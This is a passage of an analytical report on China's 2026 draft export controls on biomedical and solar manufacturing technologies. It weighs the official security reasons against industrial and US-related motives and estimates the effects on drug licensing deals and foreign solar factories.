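If the heterojunction line is finished in time, the supplier needs no licence for the work it has already done. But if the customer orders an upgrade in 2028 that uses a newer listed process, the supplier will need a licence to export that technology, even if it ships no new machine.

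## Why did China choose these technologies?

No single reason accounts for all seventeen biomedical and solar entries. The ministries cite national security and human health. Chinese industry figures talk more about keeping a technological lead, and several foreign analysts see the controls as a move in China's dispute with the United States.

| Entries | Explanation that fits best | What fits badly |
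|---|---|---|
| Pathogen modification and enhancement | Biosafety | Nothing obvious |
| Therapy platforms and target discovery | Keeping an industrial lead | Chinese companies rarely sell platforms |
| P-type heterojunction cells, perovskite and tandem modules, very thin wafers | National security, because of their use in space, and an industrial lead | Finished cells stay free to export |
| Polysilicon lines, TOPCon and back-contact cells, silver-saving contacts, edge passivation | Keeping an industrial lead | The official reason for the solar entries is national security |

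The dispute with the United States probably influenced when the solar entries appeared, but it explains few of the seventeen on its own.

### The official reasons

The MOFCOM spokesperson said that AI, biomedical and solar technologies are increasingly used in sensitive fields. For solar, the spokesperson listed space, defence, unmanned equipment and high-security infrastructure, and said exports of solar technology therefore pose a growing risk to national security. Of these four uses, only space is clearly reflected in the reported entries, which include an efficiency threshold for cells tested under AM0, the standard spectrum for sunlight in space.

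The spokesperson also said all major economies control exports in these fields to some degree, but gave no examples. Cui Fan, a trade professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea all regularly manage technology exports.

The draft's control on solar cell technology for space has a close foreign parallel. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their dual-use controls, lists space-qualified solar cells with an average efficiency above 20% under AM0, almost the same as the draft's 20.5%. But the Wassenaar list covers both the cells and the technology for making them, while the Chinese draft leaves out products. Neither the spokesperson nor Cui cited a foreign control on making ordinary solar panels.

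The exemption for products fits poorly with the security explanation. Under the draft, a foreign military could still buy Chinese heterojunction cells for a satellite or a drone, although China could restrict those cells separately under its Export Control Law. The draft would restrict the buyer's access to the technology for making them. That could also serve China's security, since China could later cut off a country that has to buy its cells from Chinese factories, but this argument is about dependence rather than keeping technology out of weapons.

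Chinese officials also use "national security" broadly. The spokesperson's heading for the solar entries was "safeguarding national security and interests". In an article from The Paper that Eastmoney reprinted, Yan Dazhou, the China Minmetals scientist, said the controls protect the country's energy and economic security. In *Technology as leverage*, a commentary for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, Irekvist Rehn (2026) argues that China's export controls are part of a long-standing strategy that ties technological capability to national power and regime security. If officials regard a dominant solar industry as part of national security, evidence of an industrial motive does not show that the official reason is false.

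The spokesperson called the revision a routine part of managing technology trade. The procedure is routine, but the pace is less so. The ministries waited seven years before first revising the catalogue and another twelve before revising it again, whereas this draft came 15 months after the most recent revision.

The spokesperson also said that the revision "does not target any specific country, region or entity" (China Daily's translation, in *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026). The reported solar and biomedical entries support this, because they apply to every destination. But a neutrally worded rule can still affect one country far more than others, and officials can write it with that country in mind.

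### Why the cell entries point to space

The draft does not mention space as a market for solar cells, but Eastmoney says space is clearly the target, because the industry regards p-type heterojunction cells and perovskite tandem cells as the main designs for space in the short and medium term. A company that makes panels only for roofs and solar farms also has no reason to test its cells under AM0, the spectrum of sunlight outside the atmosphere.

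Satellites have traditionally used solar cells made from gallium arsenide and related materials. These are more efficient than silicon cells and withstand radiation well, but they cost far too much for a power station or a large data centre in orbit. Factories already mass-produce silicon cells cheaply, and p-type cells withstand radiation better than other silicon cells.

Perovskite solar cells can produce a lot of power for each kilogram that a rocket has to lift, because their absorbing layer is very thin and can be put on a light backing. Moisture damage, their worst weakness on the ground, is less of a problem in orbit, where there is no moisture. A satellite in low orbit may also need its cells for only about five years, far less than a rooftop panel would, though the cells still have to survive strong ultraviolet light and repeated heating and cooling.

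The reported ban on technology for wafers of 70 micrometres or thinner fits the same purpose. A cell at the draft's AM0 threshold produces 279 watts per square metre, so 100 gigawatts would need about 358 square kilometres of cells. If 70-micrometre wafers were as efficient as ordinary 130-micrometre ones, they would cut the weight of silicon to be launched from about 109,000 tonnes to 58,000 tonnes.

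China may also have had reasons other than space for these entries. Tandem cells are a leading candidate for the next generation of ground panels. Global Times, a state newspaper, said heterojunction cells were listed for their uses in space. It gave an industrial reason for the perovskite entry: perovskite could greatly raise efficiency, and Chinese companies lead the world in it.

The polysilicon entry is even harder to connect with space. One production line at the 30,000-tonne threshold could make enough polysilicon for about 15 gigawatts of solar panels a year, far more than all the satellites in orbit use. The space industry would need that much only if companies built orbital data centres as large as those SpaceX has proposed.

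### The complaint about complete factories

Chinese solar companies have been losing money. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes price wars and significant losses at the largest manufacturers. The top five cut their workforce by more than 30% in 2024, and over 40 smaller companies filed for bankruptcy, sold themselves or left the market.

An equipment maker with few orders at home can still sell machines to foreign factories. According to Eastmoney, it was not unusual for Chinese companies to supply everything a foreign plant needed, including equipment, processes, technical services and staff training. Industry critics said these companies were giving foreign rivals a cheap "blood transfusion". The article also says that some countries require foreign investors to share their core processes and do not let them hold a majority stake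 in the factory.

Jia Rui, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics, expanded on this complaint in an essay quoted in the article. He wrote that some countries block Chinese panels with tariffs while trying to attract the companies and engineers who know how to make them. He named India's production subsidies, the US Inflation Reduction Act and the EU's Net-Zero Industry Act. He believed some Chinese companies were moving core processes and production settings abroad for short-term profit. He recommended leaving mature technology open to trade and controlling only the most advanced.

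The draft follows much the same pattern. It does not restrict technology below the thresholds, and the spokesperson promised that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue when they were no longer advanced. A government that mainly wanted to protect a lead would make that promise. The promise is also compatible with a security motive, since an outdated process may be of little use to a foreign military. But its military value would depend on what it was used for, not on whether Chinese factories had adopted a better process.

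A polysilicon plant in Oman illustrates the critics' fear that exporting Chinese technology creates foreign competitors, but it also shows that an imported factory does not automatically become a serious competitor. Lü Jinbiao, the energy specialist, told The Paper that apart from its international capital, the 100,000-tonne plant depended on Chinese equipment, design, engineering, management and technical staff. It started production in February 2026 and has already stopped because its costs were too high. Tan Youru of BloombergNEF said in the same article that cheap, reliable energy and experienced workers matter as well as machines, and that foreign manufacturers would find it very hard to overtake China.

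Some of the draft's supporters would gain from it. Industry sources told The Paper that under the controls, foreign factories would take longer to buy machines and reach full output, which would slow the growth of world supply. That delay would benefit solar cell makers, while equipment makers would lose orders. Chen Gang, whose company Aiko makes solar cells, told China Daily that the controls would move competition "from price to quality and value", although equipment makers might have to adjust.

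China's restrictions on India are some of the best evidence for the industrial explanation. AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026), a Reuters report, says Beijing had already curbed exports of solar-manufacturing technology to India. Analysts cited in the report saw this as an attempt to preserve China's dominance while India built up its own industry. A dispute with Washington does not easily explain restrictions on India, though one analyst told The Paper of a rumour that some machines sold to India were really for the United States.

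The ministries were also interested in solar controls before the American plans of 2026. They proposed the wafer entry in December 2022, and The China Project's *China drafts new export controls to shore up solar dominance* (2023) described it as an attempt to strengthen a lead of about 95% in critical solar technologies.

### Tesla, SpaceX and the consultations of spring 2026

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, announced plans to greatly expand solar manufacturing in the United States to power data centres on Earth and in orbit. Eastmoney reports a goal of 100 gigawatts for each company, with Tesla making panels for use on the ground and SpaceX making them for use in space. Trivium China's *Tesla turns to China in solar push* (2026), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, appears to give 100 gigawatts as the total for both companies by 2028.

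Musk's staff visited several Chinese solar companies. In March, Reuters reported that Tesla wanted to buy $2.9 billion of equipment from Chinese suppliers, including Suzhou Maxwell, S.C New Energy and Laplace. pv magazine's *Assessing Elon Musk's massive 100 GW solar ambitions* (2026) compares this with a benchmark of $3.5 billion, the cheapest Chinese suppliers' price for machines that could make 100 gigawatts of TOPCon cells a year. At that price, Tesla's order would buy enough machines to make about 83 gigawatts of cells a year, so it fits one 100-gigawatt plan better than two.

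In early April, planning officials in some provinces and cities urgently summoned local equipment makers, asked about their exports and gave them guidance, according to trade media cited by Eastmoney. MOFCOM later called in some producers of solar materials and equipment to discuss whether to control exports of solar machines.

On 15 April Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on exports of the most advanced solar technology to the United States, citing five people with knowledge of the talks. Three of the sources said officials had visited Suzhou Maxwell after the news of Tesla's interest. Two said the talks with Maxwell focused on shipments to the United States, including equipment for heterojunction cells. The officials had not settled on a rule, and other Chinese suppliers kept negotiating with American customers and shipping to them. By May, *How China's HJT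 curb accelerates domestic consolidation and redefines solar competition* (Huang, 2026) had discussed reported plans for export rules on heterojunction equipment, which it connected with aerospace.

This is the strongest evidence that the American plans influenced the draft. It comes mostly from anonymous sources, but The Paper and Reuters describe similar meetings in the same month, and heterojunction equipment did appear in the October text.

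The draft would still be a poor way to stop Tesla's order. It would ban exports of perovskite, fluidised-bed and very thin wafer technology, none of which is in the reported order. Heterojunction and TOPCon technology would only need a licence. If the heterojunction entry covers only p-type cells, it would affect SpaceX's plans for space more than Tesla's plans for the ground. The draft also came late. The suppliers were due to deliver the machines by late 2026, and equipment that arrived by 10 November would escape certain US tariffs, according to CleanTechnica's *Is SpaceX & Tesla 100-Gigawatt/Year US Solar System Production Plan Realistic?* (2026). The draft came out 25 days before the tariff deadline, and it requires only registration until the list is final.

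A licence requirement could be useful in negotiations. If the ministries banned a technology outright, they could offer a foreign government access to it only by changing the catalogue. With a licence requirement, they can approve one sale, delay another and refuse a third. The restricted solar entries would therefore give China more bargaining power than the prohibited ones.

The industrial and American explanations also overlap. Trivium wrote in April that if Tesla succeeded, Chinese manufacturers would lose a large potential customer and could gain a strong competitor. Xu Xiaohua, chairman of the heterojunction manufacturer Huasun, told the magazine Caijing that Musk wanted to use the industry's downturn to acquire equipment and talent. Both described a commercial threat, and China might have written similar rules if a European company of Tesla's size had posed it.

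### Foreign buyers of Chinese drug platforms

The official statement explains the pathogen ban, which rests on health and biosecurity, much better than it explains the other four biomedical entries. The spokesperson's other two points were about orderly international cooperation and shared progress in health, and mostly described exemptions. The spokesperson did not name any danger in a foreign company owning a CAR-T platform, and under the draft that company could still license the platform and use it to treat foreign patients.

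People in the industry gave a commercial reason instead. Kang Zisheng of Haoyue Capital told Zou that foreign drug companies and dollar investment funds had been coming to China in recent years to "sweep up goods", and that the draft was the regulators' response. Shao Liming, the Fudan professor, said the draft was meant to prevent a permanent loss of core technology. Zhu Haidan, the Frost & Sullivan analyst, said a company that keeps its platform can continue using its early investment for research in China.

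Overseas licensing deals for new Chinese drugs exceeded $130 billion in 2025, and China now accounts for about 30% of new drugs in development worldwide, according to Global Times. But sales of whole platforms are rare, and commentators usually cite AstraZeneca's purchase of Gracell as the example. The ban therefore looks mainly like a precaution against future sales.

Kang's account also suggests why the ministries chose these fields. He said Chinese companies working on cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs and pathogens are now close to the world's best, and have advantages in cost and execution where engineering matters. A platform of manufacturing processes contains this kind of engineering strength.

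The ministries seem to have considered a longer list. Citing the Korea Biotechnology Industry Organization, Lee (이, 2026) reports in *China's Biotech Export Controls Are Imminent* that a version leaked in June 2026 covered antibodies and small-molecule targeted drugs as well as small nucleic acid drugs and cell and gene therapy. Many ordinary drug deals are based on antibodies and small molecules. If the leak was genuine, the ministries removed the fields where controls would have disrupted the most business.

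Other policies had similar aims. *Amid a flurry of biotech deals, China looks to keep innovation at home* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a new Chinese regulatory pathway that promises patients faster access to advanced therapies and may change how foreign companies license them.

### American measures on Chinese biotechnology

The US government was restricting ties with Chinese biotechnology over the same period. Lee writes that Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, at the end of 2025. It limits American investment in foreign AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, and lets the Treasury secretary add other technologies. A bill introduced in 2026, the Biotechnology Investment National Security Act, would go further on medicine by requiring the Treasury to review drug licences, joint ventures and share purchases involving China.

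By September the Treasury was expected to be more lenient. China Money Network's *Chinese Biotech Deals Poised for Growth Amid Easing US Restrictions* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the planned rules would let American companies license most Chinese drugs, except those connected with pathogens or with biotechnology that could become a weapon.

The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October, six days after the Chinese draft. The proposal covers far more kinds of medicine than the draft does. China Economic Review's *US Treasury considers investment controls on Chinese biotech* (2026) lists small-molecule drugs, polymers, vaccines, blood products, allergy products, cell and gene therapies, antibodies and other therapeutic proteins, and the systems that deliver them. Barrie (2026) explains in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* that the rule would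 affect share purchases and NewCo deals but not licensing. Comments are due by 7 December, and the Treasury is due to finish the rule by March 2027.

The US and Chinese governments described almost opposite risks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US aim was to stop adversaries from using American investment to develop critical technologies, according to China Money Network. China's foreign ministry said China's measures guard against losing control of its technology in sensitive fields.

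EconoTimes' *China Opposes U.S. Plan That Would Add Biotech to Investment Controls* (2026) reports that MOFCOM opposed the American proposal and reserved the right to respond. If China meant the biomedical entries as bargaining power against the proposal, they were a weak choice. Large foreign drug companies get access to Chinese drugs mainly through licensing, which the draft leaves almost untouched. A threat to stop or slow those licences would have worried American companies much more than a ban on platform sales, which seldom happen.

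China and the United States broadly agree on biosafety. China would ban exports of technology for enhancing pathogens, and the American plans reported in September also made an exception for pathogens. China's ban would make sense even without a trade dispute between the two countries.

### What the dates can show

Several analysts link the draft to the trade dispute or Western policy. Jung Yoon-taek, head of a Korean institute for pharmaceutical strategy, told Lee that China appeared to be standing up to American regulation. In PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia called the draft a possible response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI, robotics and other key technologies. The trade specialist Wendy Cutler said the draft showed how fragile the truce between China and the United States was, and warned of American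 retaliation, according to China Money Network. However, Irekvist Rehn argued in an April 2026 commentary that China's export controls in general are not a short-term reaction to American measures.

The simplest version of the first view, that the Chinese draft was a reply to the Treasury's proposal, cannot be right because the proposal came out six days later. The Treasury is also very unlikely to have written a detailed rule on so many kinds of medicine in those six days. But each government had good reason to expect the other's move, because the COINS Act was already law, the Chinese list had reportedly leaked in June, and Reuters had described the American plans in September. The Chinese ministries could therefore have prepared their draft with the American rules in mind before those rules were published.

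For solar, official visits in April followed Tesla's inquiries in March, which suggests that the American order caught officials' attention. But the ministries had proposed a solar entry more than three years earlier, so the order cannot explain the original proposal. Musk's plans better explain why the ministries revived the idea and why they paid attention to heterojunction cells, which the 2022 draft did not mention.

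Relations between China and the United States in October 2026 are also ambiguous evidence. The two countries were making progress in talks on AI safety, and after President Xi's visit to the United States they had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. That makes the draft look less like retaliation, but if China expected more negotiations, it might have wanted new controls to trade away. China has suspended controls before. According to Reuters, it announced licence requirements for advanced batteries in 2025 and then put them on hold until November 2026.

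The ministries' licensing decisions would be better evidence of China's motives than the timing of the draft. If they approved heterojunction production lines for European buyers but refused them to American ones, it would be hard to believe China's denial that the controls target a particular country. If they refused both American and Indian buyers but approved customers who were unlikely to become competitors, the case that China is protecting its industry would be stronger.

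## What would change for drug companies and for solar factories abroad?

The draft would affect drug companies mainly when their owners want to sell the whole business. It would affect solar factories abroad when they order or upgrade a production line.

### How large is the drug trade?

Chinese companies will probably receive much less than the $130 billion in overseas licensing deals that Global Times reported for 2025. The newspaper gave no breakdown of the figure, but drug companies usually announce the most that a deal could pay. That maximum includes an upfront payment, often less than a tenth of the total, and milestone payments that the buyer owes only if the drug passes trials, wins approval or reaches sales targets.

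Suppose a foreign company announces a licence worth up to $1 billion. It pays $60 million upfront and another $40 million in milestones before the drug fails its next trial. The Chinese company has received $100 million, but the deal still counts as $1 billion in the annual total.

Neither Global Times nor the brokers' count on CFi.CN shows how much of the trade is in cell and gene therapy or siRNA. Kang Zisheng of Haoyue Capital told Zou that both fields have been popular with foreign partners. Only about five of the 121 deals in the brokers' count transferred ownership, so the share at risk is still small.

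Most deals would continue because the buyer wants a particular drug. A large company that lacks a CAR-T product needs the rights to one, its trial data and a way to make it. It doesn't need to own the platform used to invent more. The Chinese company gets the money it needs for clinical trials from the licence, and can use the same platform to develop another candidate for another partner. The brokers call this "selling the rights, not the root". They also expect little disruption for Chinese contract research and manufacturing companies.

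People who forecast calm have some financial interest in it. Kang's firm is an investment bank, and brokers earn money when clients trade drug shares. But their count of deals and the draft's exemption for licensing both support the forecast.

Zou's article and the CFi.CN summary came out within about two weeks of the draft, and neither names a deal that a company delayed or restructured because of it. At least one cell therapy company, JW Therapeutics, has since signed a large agreement, a licence and assignment deal with Eureka that it announced on 9 November. Companies often negotiate for many months, so the number of deals signed in late 2026 is weak evidence about talks that the draft may have discouraged.

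### What would founders and investors lose?

Investors in a young biotech company usually recover their money when it goes public or a larger company buys it. For a Chinese company with a valuable platform, the best offer may come from a foreign drug company, as it did for Gracell. Controls would probably rule out such a sale if the business included a platform listed in the draft.

Kang expects little effect for some time because few recent deals involved buying a whole platform. Zhu Haidan, the Frost & Sullivan analyst, expects more change and told Zou that companies would have to reconsider when to make deals, on what conditions to complete them and how to recover their money. Her forecast covers not only the number of deals, as Kang's does, but also what investors will pay for a company years before anyone offers to buy it.

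A rare sale can make up much of a young company's value. The figures below are invented to show how:

| Outcome | Chance | Value to shareholders | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign drug company buys the business | 10% | $1,200 million | $120 million |
| The company lists its shares | 20% | $600 million | $120 million |
| The company has little success | 70% | $50 million | $35 million |

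The expected value is $275 million. If the foreign buyer disappears and a Chinese buyer pays half as much, it falls 22% to $215 million. If no other buyer appears and the company ends up with little success, it falls 42% to $160 million. The second case is too pessimistic for most companies, since one that could attract a $1.2 billion offer could probably license its drugs for a good price. But even in the first case, investors would pay less for shares at the start.

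Owners could still put a single drug candidate into a separate company and sell that company abroad while the platform stays in China. They could also license the platform to several foreign users, which might eventually earn more than a sale. Zhu thinks companies will weigh a disappointing exit against this later income. But licence income can take many years to arrive, and a venture fund normally has to repay its own investors after about ten years.

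Large Chinese drug companies could gain because they would face fewer rival bidders. Foreign drug companies could no longer buy a platform and its team together, though they could still pay for the drugs the platform produces.

The US Treasury's proposed limits on equity deals would add to the pressure on Chinese start-ups when they first raise money. Under the two proposals, an American fund might be unable to buy shares in a Chinese cell therapy start-up, and a foreign drug company might be unable to buy the start-up later. Both governments would leave licensing largely open. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, wrote that the staff who negotiate licensing deals could breathe "a measured sigh of relief".

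Industry insiders told Yicai Global they expect the licensing boom to continue. Licensing is already a key source of money for Chinese drugmakers, and those that cannot raise enough from shareholders may have to license their drugs sooner. A company that licenses a drug before its main trials usually gets a lower price, because the buyer takes on more of the risk.

### What do solar factories abroad buy from China?

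Foreign solar manufacturers buy both machines and half-finished products from China. The capacity shares below are the industry association's figures, as Eastmoney gives them:

| Stage | China's share of world capacity, 2025 | Typical purchases from China |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 95.3% | Reactors, recycling units, plant design |
| Wafers | 96.4% | Crystal pullers and wire saws, or finished wafers |
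| Cells | 90.3% | Coating and printing machines, or finished cells |
| Modules | 76.2% | Assembly machines, cells, glass |

Outside China, module assembly has grown much faster than the earlier stages of production. Countries other than China have 23.8% of the world's module assembly capacity but only 3.6% of its wafer capacity. Their module factories make up the shortfall mostly with Chinese wafers and cells, whose export the draft would not restrict.

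**India and the United States** have expanded module production quickly but still lack cell and wafer factories, Tan Youru of BloombergNEF told The Paper. Manufacturers there need machines and process knowledge to make cells and wafers, so the draft would affect their next investments more than the module factories they already run. Indian companies already had trouble before October because of the earlier Chinese curbs that AsiaOne reported. Tesla is the largest known customer in the United States.

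**In South-East Asia**, many solar factories belong to Chinese companies and can get their processes from the parent company instead of buying them. But such a transfer can still count as a technology export, and the MOFCOM spokesperson announced no exemption for solar companies' own subsidiaries. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore need a licence to install its newest cell process in its own factory in Vietnam.

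**In the Middle East**, companies have planned complete factories around Chinese technology. The Chinese manufacturer Drinda cancelled one of these, a 5-gigawatt cell plant in Oman, in November 2026, about a month after the draft. Drinda will spend the money on research, technology upgrades and raw materials instead, according to Bhambhani (2026), in *China’s Drinda Cancels Planned 5 GW Solar Cell Factory In Oman*. MEED's *Chinese firm cancels 5GW solar cell plant in Oman* (2026) attributes the cancellation to trade policies and growing geopolitical uncertainty. These could include American tariffs as well as Chinese controls, so the case is weak evidence that the draft has already stopped a factory.

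### The polysilicon plant in Oman

United Solar's polysilicon plant in the same free zone, at Sohar, is a better test of how much Chinese technology matters. The company built it with Chinese equipment and staff. Lü Jinbiao, the energy specialist, told The Paper that it is the only plant abroad with the same technology as China's polysilicon industry. TaiyangNews' *100,000 TPA Polysilicon Production Online In Oman* names Shuangliang Group as the main equipment supplier.

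The plant has a planned capacity of 100,000 tonnes a year, enough for nearly 40 gigawatts of modules according to TaiyangNews. *United Solar secures IFC financing for Oman polysilicon facility* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that United Solar had raised nearly $1.6 billion by July 2026, including $50 million from the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation.

Construction took 22 months, and production began at the end of January 2026. Ben Jia, the company's sales director, expected output of about 2,000 tonnes in March and 4,000 in April, according to OPIS's *USP’s Polysilicon Project Goes Live in Oman, Eyes US and India Markets*. At 4,000 tonnes a month, the first of the plant's two lines, each with a capacity of 50,000 tonnes a year, would have been running almost at capacity. But *United Solar's goal to diversify polysilicon supply outside of China* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026)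 reported that in late August the company was still increasing production on that line, and that starting the second depended on the market. By 21 October the plant had stopped operating.

United Solar shut down production for six months. Lü blamed its high costs, but *Polysilicon News*, published by the German polysilicon market specialist Bernreuter Research, attributes the shutdown to lower demand than expected. Both explanations can be true, since a plant with lower costs might have found more customers.

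In early 2026 the price of polysilicon fell below what it cost even Chinese companies to make, and sales at the Chinese producer Daqo collapsed, according to Bernreuter Research's *Daqo’s sales crash as the polysilicon price falls below costs*. A new plant that could not make money at those prices might still be profitable in a normal market.

United Solar also had few possible customers. Polysilicon makers sell to companies that grow crystals and cut them into wafers, and nearly all the capacity for that work is in China, which already had too much polysilicon. United Solar aimed to sell to the United States and India, which have few wafer factories.

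American policy was meant to help producers outside China. On 6 August the US government set a minimum import price of $21 per kilogram for polysilicon, along with price floors for products made from it, such as ingots. At 2 grams of silicon per watt, the polysilicon minimum comes to 4.2 cents per watt of solar panel. United Solar (2026) welcomed the measure and hoped to profit from it. The minimum price prevents cheaper suppliers from undercutting United Solar in the American market, but it cannot quickly create the wafer factories that would buy the silicon. The plant stopped within 11 weeks of the announcement.

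Producers with other technology have had better results. OCI TerraSus, which makes polysilicon in Malaysia, improved its profit margins during 2026 and plans to double its capacity by 2029. PV Tech's *OCI Holdings to double polysilicon production to meet US demand* reports that the parent company is expanding to meet American demand and that foreign suppliers can earn a premium in the US market. OCI also benefits from not being a "prohibited foreign entity", an American label for companies whose ties to China or certain other countries can cost their customers tax credits.

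Technical experience alone does not secure a market. The German company Wacker has made polysilicon for decades. Bernreuter Research's *Weak demand still weighed on polysilicon makers’ results in Q2* reports that its chief executive, Christian Hartel, said American trade policy and customers' reactions would determine whether Wacker kept making solar-grade silicon or closed one of its three polysilicon plants.

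For polysilicon, customers, prices and trade rules therefore seem to be larger barriers than access to the newest Chinese process. The process still matters, because United Solar could hardly have built such a large plant in Oman in 22 months without it. Each of the plant's lines is well above the draft's 30,000-tonne threshold, so a Chinese supplier would need a licence to build a copy after the final list takes effect, and perhaps to finish bringing the second Omani line into operation.

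The result may be different for cells, because cells made with an older process usually produce less power from the same wafer, while polysilicon from an older plant can be as pure as that from a new one.

### Would new factories be slower and more expensive?

Tan expects foreign manufacturers to find equipment that meets their needs, because machines slightly behind the best Chinese ones could still be exported freely. Foreign factories already trail China's leading companies in efficiency, operating costs and the share of their output good enough to sell.

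India Ratings and Research, a credit rating agency, is less optimistic. It expects that Indian companies adding ingot and wafer production may face delays and higher costs, especially those starting a new round of investment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 12 Solar Manufacturing Technologies* (2026). This matches the slower start-up abroad that Chinese industry sources predicted.

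None of these forecasters is entirely neutral. Chinese cell makers would benefit if foreign rivals were slow, and some may overstate how certain that is. Rating agencies warn lenders about risks, so they have reason to mention a delay that may never happen. BloombergNEF sells research to investors and companies in many countries and has less to gain from either result.

The forecasts are compatible, because Tan is discussing whether a foreign company can buy a workable production line, and India Ratings is discussing how much longer and more expensive the purchase could become. A rough calculation helps to compare the costs. At the cheapest Chinese price in pv magazine's benchmark, machines for a factory making 5 gigawatts of TOPCon cells a year cost about $175 million. The other assumptions are invented round figures:

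- **A nine-week wait for a licence.** If money costs the owner 10% a year, the wait adds about $3 million, less than 2% of the price of the machines.
- **A six-month delay.** The same calculation gives about $9 million, or 5%. Wages and lost sales would add more.
- **An older process.** A factory that makes cells with an efficiency of 24% instead of 25% needs about 4% more wafers, glass and other materials to produce the same power. If those materials cost 10 cents per watt, the factory spends an extra $21 million or so every year.

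A lasting gap in efficiency could therefore cost foreign factories much more than the licensing procedure. Whether they face one depends largely on the threshold for TOPCon, the cell design most would probably choose. No published account gives that figure. A threshold near the best Chinese results would affect few foreign orders, while one near the industry average would make licences a routine part of building a cell factory.

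A refusal would be worse than either, because the owner would have to choose a process below the threshold or find a supplier outside China, probably at a higher price. Lenders may also charge more for a project whose main equipment needs MOFCOM's approval, even if the ministry eventually grants it.

An industry observer told The Paper that the rules would also constrain Chinese equipment makers that sell complete process packages or license the technology for whole factories. The observer expects these suppliers to earn more from finished products, permitted machines and patent licences in the longer term.

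### Would controls speed up foreign development?

The history of Chinese polysilicon suggests that buying technology is a quick way to catch up. After importing the modified Siemens process, Chinese companies learned to make the equipment themselves and developed their own recycling process, according to Lü. Companies in India or the United States would find it harder to do the same if China refused to sell them the technology to start with.

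Controls can also encourage competitors. A European, Japanese or American machine builder could offer a production line that needs no Chinese licence, with engineers whom the Chinese government cannot call home. Customers might pay more for that security, especially after one or two well-publicised licence refusals, and their orders would fund improvements to the builder's machines.

But the draft weakens this incentive because it doesn't restrict exports of the products themselves. A foreign company that spent years developing its own wafer or cell process would still have to compete with cheap Chinese wafers and cells. It would have a better chance in a country that keeps those products out or pays extra for alternatives. OCI announced its expansion in Malaysia months before the draft, with the American market in mind. This suggests that trade barriers in importing countries can do more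 for foreign production than a Chinese export control.

In established technologies such as TOPCon, the draft is therefore more likely to slow foreign factories for several years than to produce new rivals. In perovskite and tandem modules, it could instead help new rivals emerge. Chinese companies lead there too, but the industry is young, and companies in Europe, Japan and South Korea already have their own processes, so they have less to lose from a ban on Chinese technology. Their governments would also have a new reason to fund their development.

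## Do the biomedical and solar rules follow one principle?

Several Chinese research institutes have summed up the draft as "control the root, not the fruit" (管根不管果), according to the Huxiu commentary on the "Manus effect". The root is the technology a company uses to create products, and the fruit is the products. More exactly, the principle would be that China keeps the capacity to make new products but lets the products, and some uses of that capacity, go abroad.

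This principle fits the rule for drug platforms well. A company could sell a drug, license its platform or use the platform for a foreign client, but could not sell the platform. The principle also seems to fit solar, where companies could keep exporting panels but could not always export the processes for making them.

But the free export of products is weak evidence for the principle. The catalogue generally restricts technologies, not products, as the US law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) explained when the ministries proposed an earlier revision. Drugs and panels would therefore have stayed outside the controls even if the ministries had not been following the principle. The rules for the technology itself are a better test.

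| Technology | What the draft controls | What marks the boundary | Can a company license it abroad without selling it? | Is published knowledge exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and gene therapy platforms, siRNA platforms | Reusable sets of methods | Ownership | Yes, with no export licence | No exemption announced |
| Target discovery | Methods of finding and validating new targets | Novelty of the target, and ownership | Yes, with an automatic licence | No exemption announced |
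| Pathogens | Methods of modifying and enhancing them | Danger | Probably not | No exemption announced |
| Restricted solar technology | Advanced processes and some machines | Mostly capacity, size or efficiency | Only with an ordinary licence | No exemption announced |
| Banned solar technology | The most advanced processes and some machines | Type of process, sometimes with a figure | No | No exemption announced |
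| Restricted AI technology | Technology for models, agents and computing clusters | Whether the technology leaves China | Only with a licence, which is automatic in some cases | Yes, if it is already public |

### One deal under four rules

Suppose a Chinese company lets a foreign manufacturer use one of its processes. It keeps all the patents, sends the technical documents and has its engineers train the manufacturer's staff. Under the final list, the result would depend on the field:

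- If the process is a cell therapy platform, the company needs no export licence.
- If it is a TOPCon cell process above the threshold, the company needs an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse.
- If it is a banned perovskite process, the company may not share it at all.
- If the company instead installs a restricted AI model on the manufacturer's own servers, it needs a licence for that too.

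In all four deals, the manufacturer gains an ability it did not have, and the Chinese company still owns the technology. If the ministries only wanted to keep productive capacity in China, they would treat the deals alike.

The ministries are protecting China's own access to drug platforms with the biomedical rule, and its lead in solar with the solar rule. The biomedical rule prevents a Chinese company from losing its platform but lets a foreign company acquire much the same capacity under licence. The solar rule prevents a foreign factory from acquiring an advanced process, even though the Chinese supplier would still have the process after sharing it.

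A plausible reason for this is that Chinese drug companies need foreign partners to pay for large trials and sell their drugs abroad. Wang Han, the Huiye lawyer, told Zou that the regulators encourage drug companies to exchange "technology for market" (以技术换市场) while the technological base stays in China. Her phrase reverses "market for technology", China's older policy of giving foreign companies access to its market in return for their know-how. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-chair of the China Medicinal Biotechnology Association, similarly told Zou that the draft should prevent the loss of control over core technology without obstructing normal business.

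Solar manufacturers have less to gain from such an exchange. China already dominates the first three stages of production, and a foreign factory using a Chinese process is more likely to compete with Chinese manufacturers than to open a market for them. This is an inference from the two industries' positions, because the MOFCOM spokesperson did not explain why the rules differ.

The words "new products" also fit solar badly. A CAR-T platform can yield new drug candidates, but a polysilicon line only makes more polysilicon, and a process that saves silver makes an existing cell cheaper. To cover solar, the principle would have to be about making products well and cheaply rather than inventing them. The controls on solar machines fit that version, because a factory that buys an advanced machine gains part of the capacity to make the product.

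### The ministries' earlier approach to biomedicine

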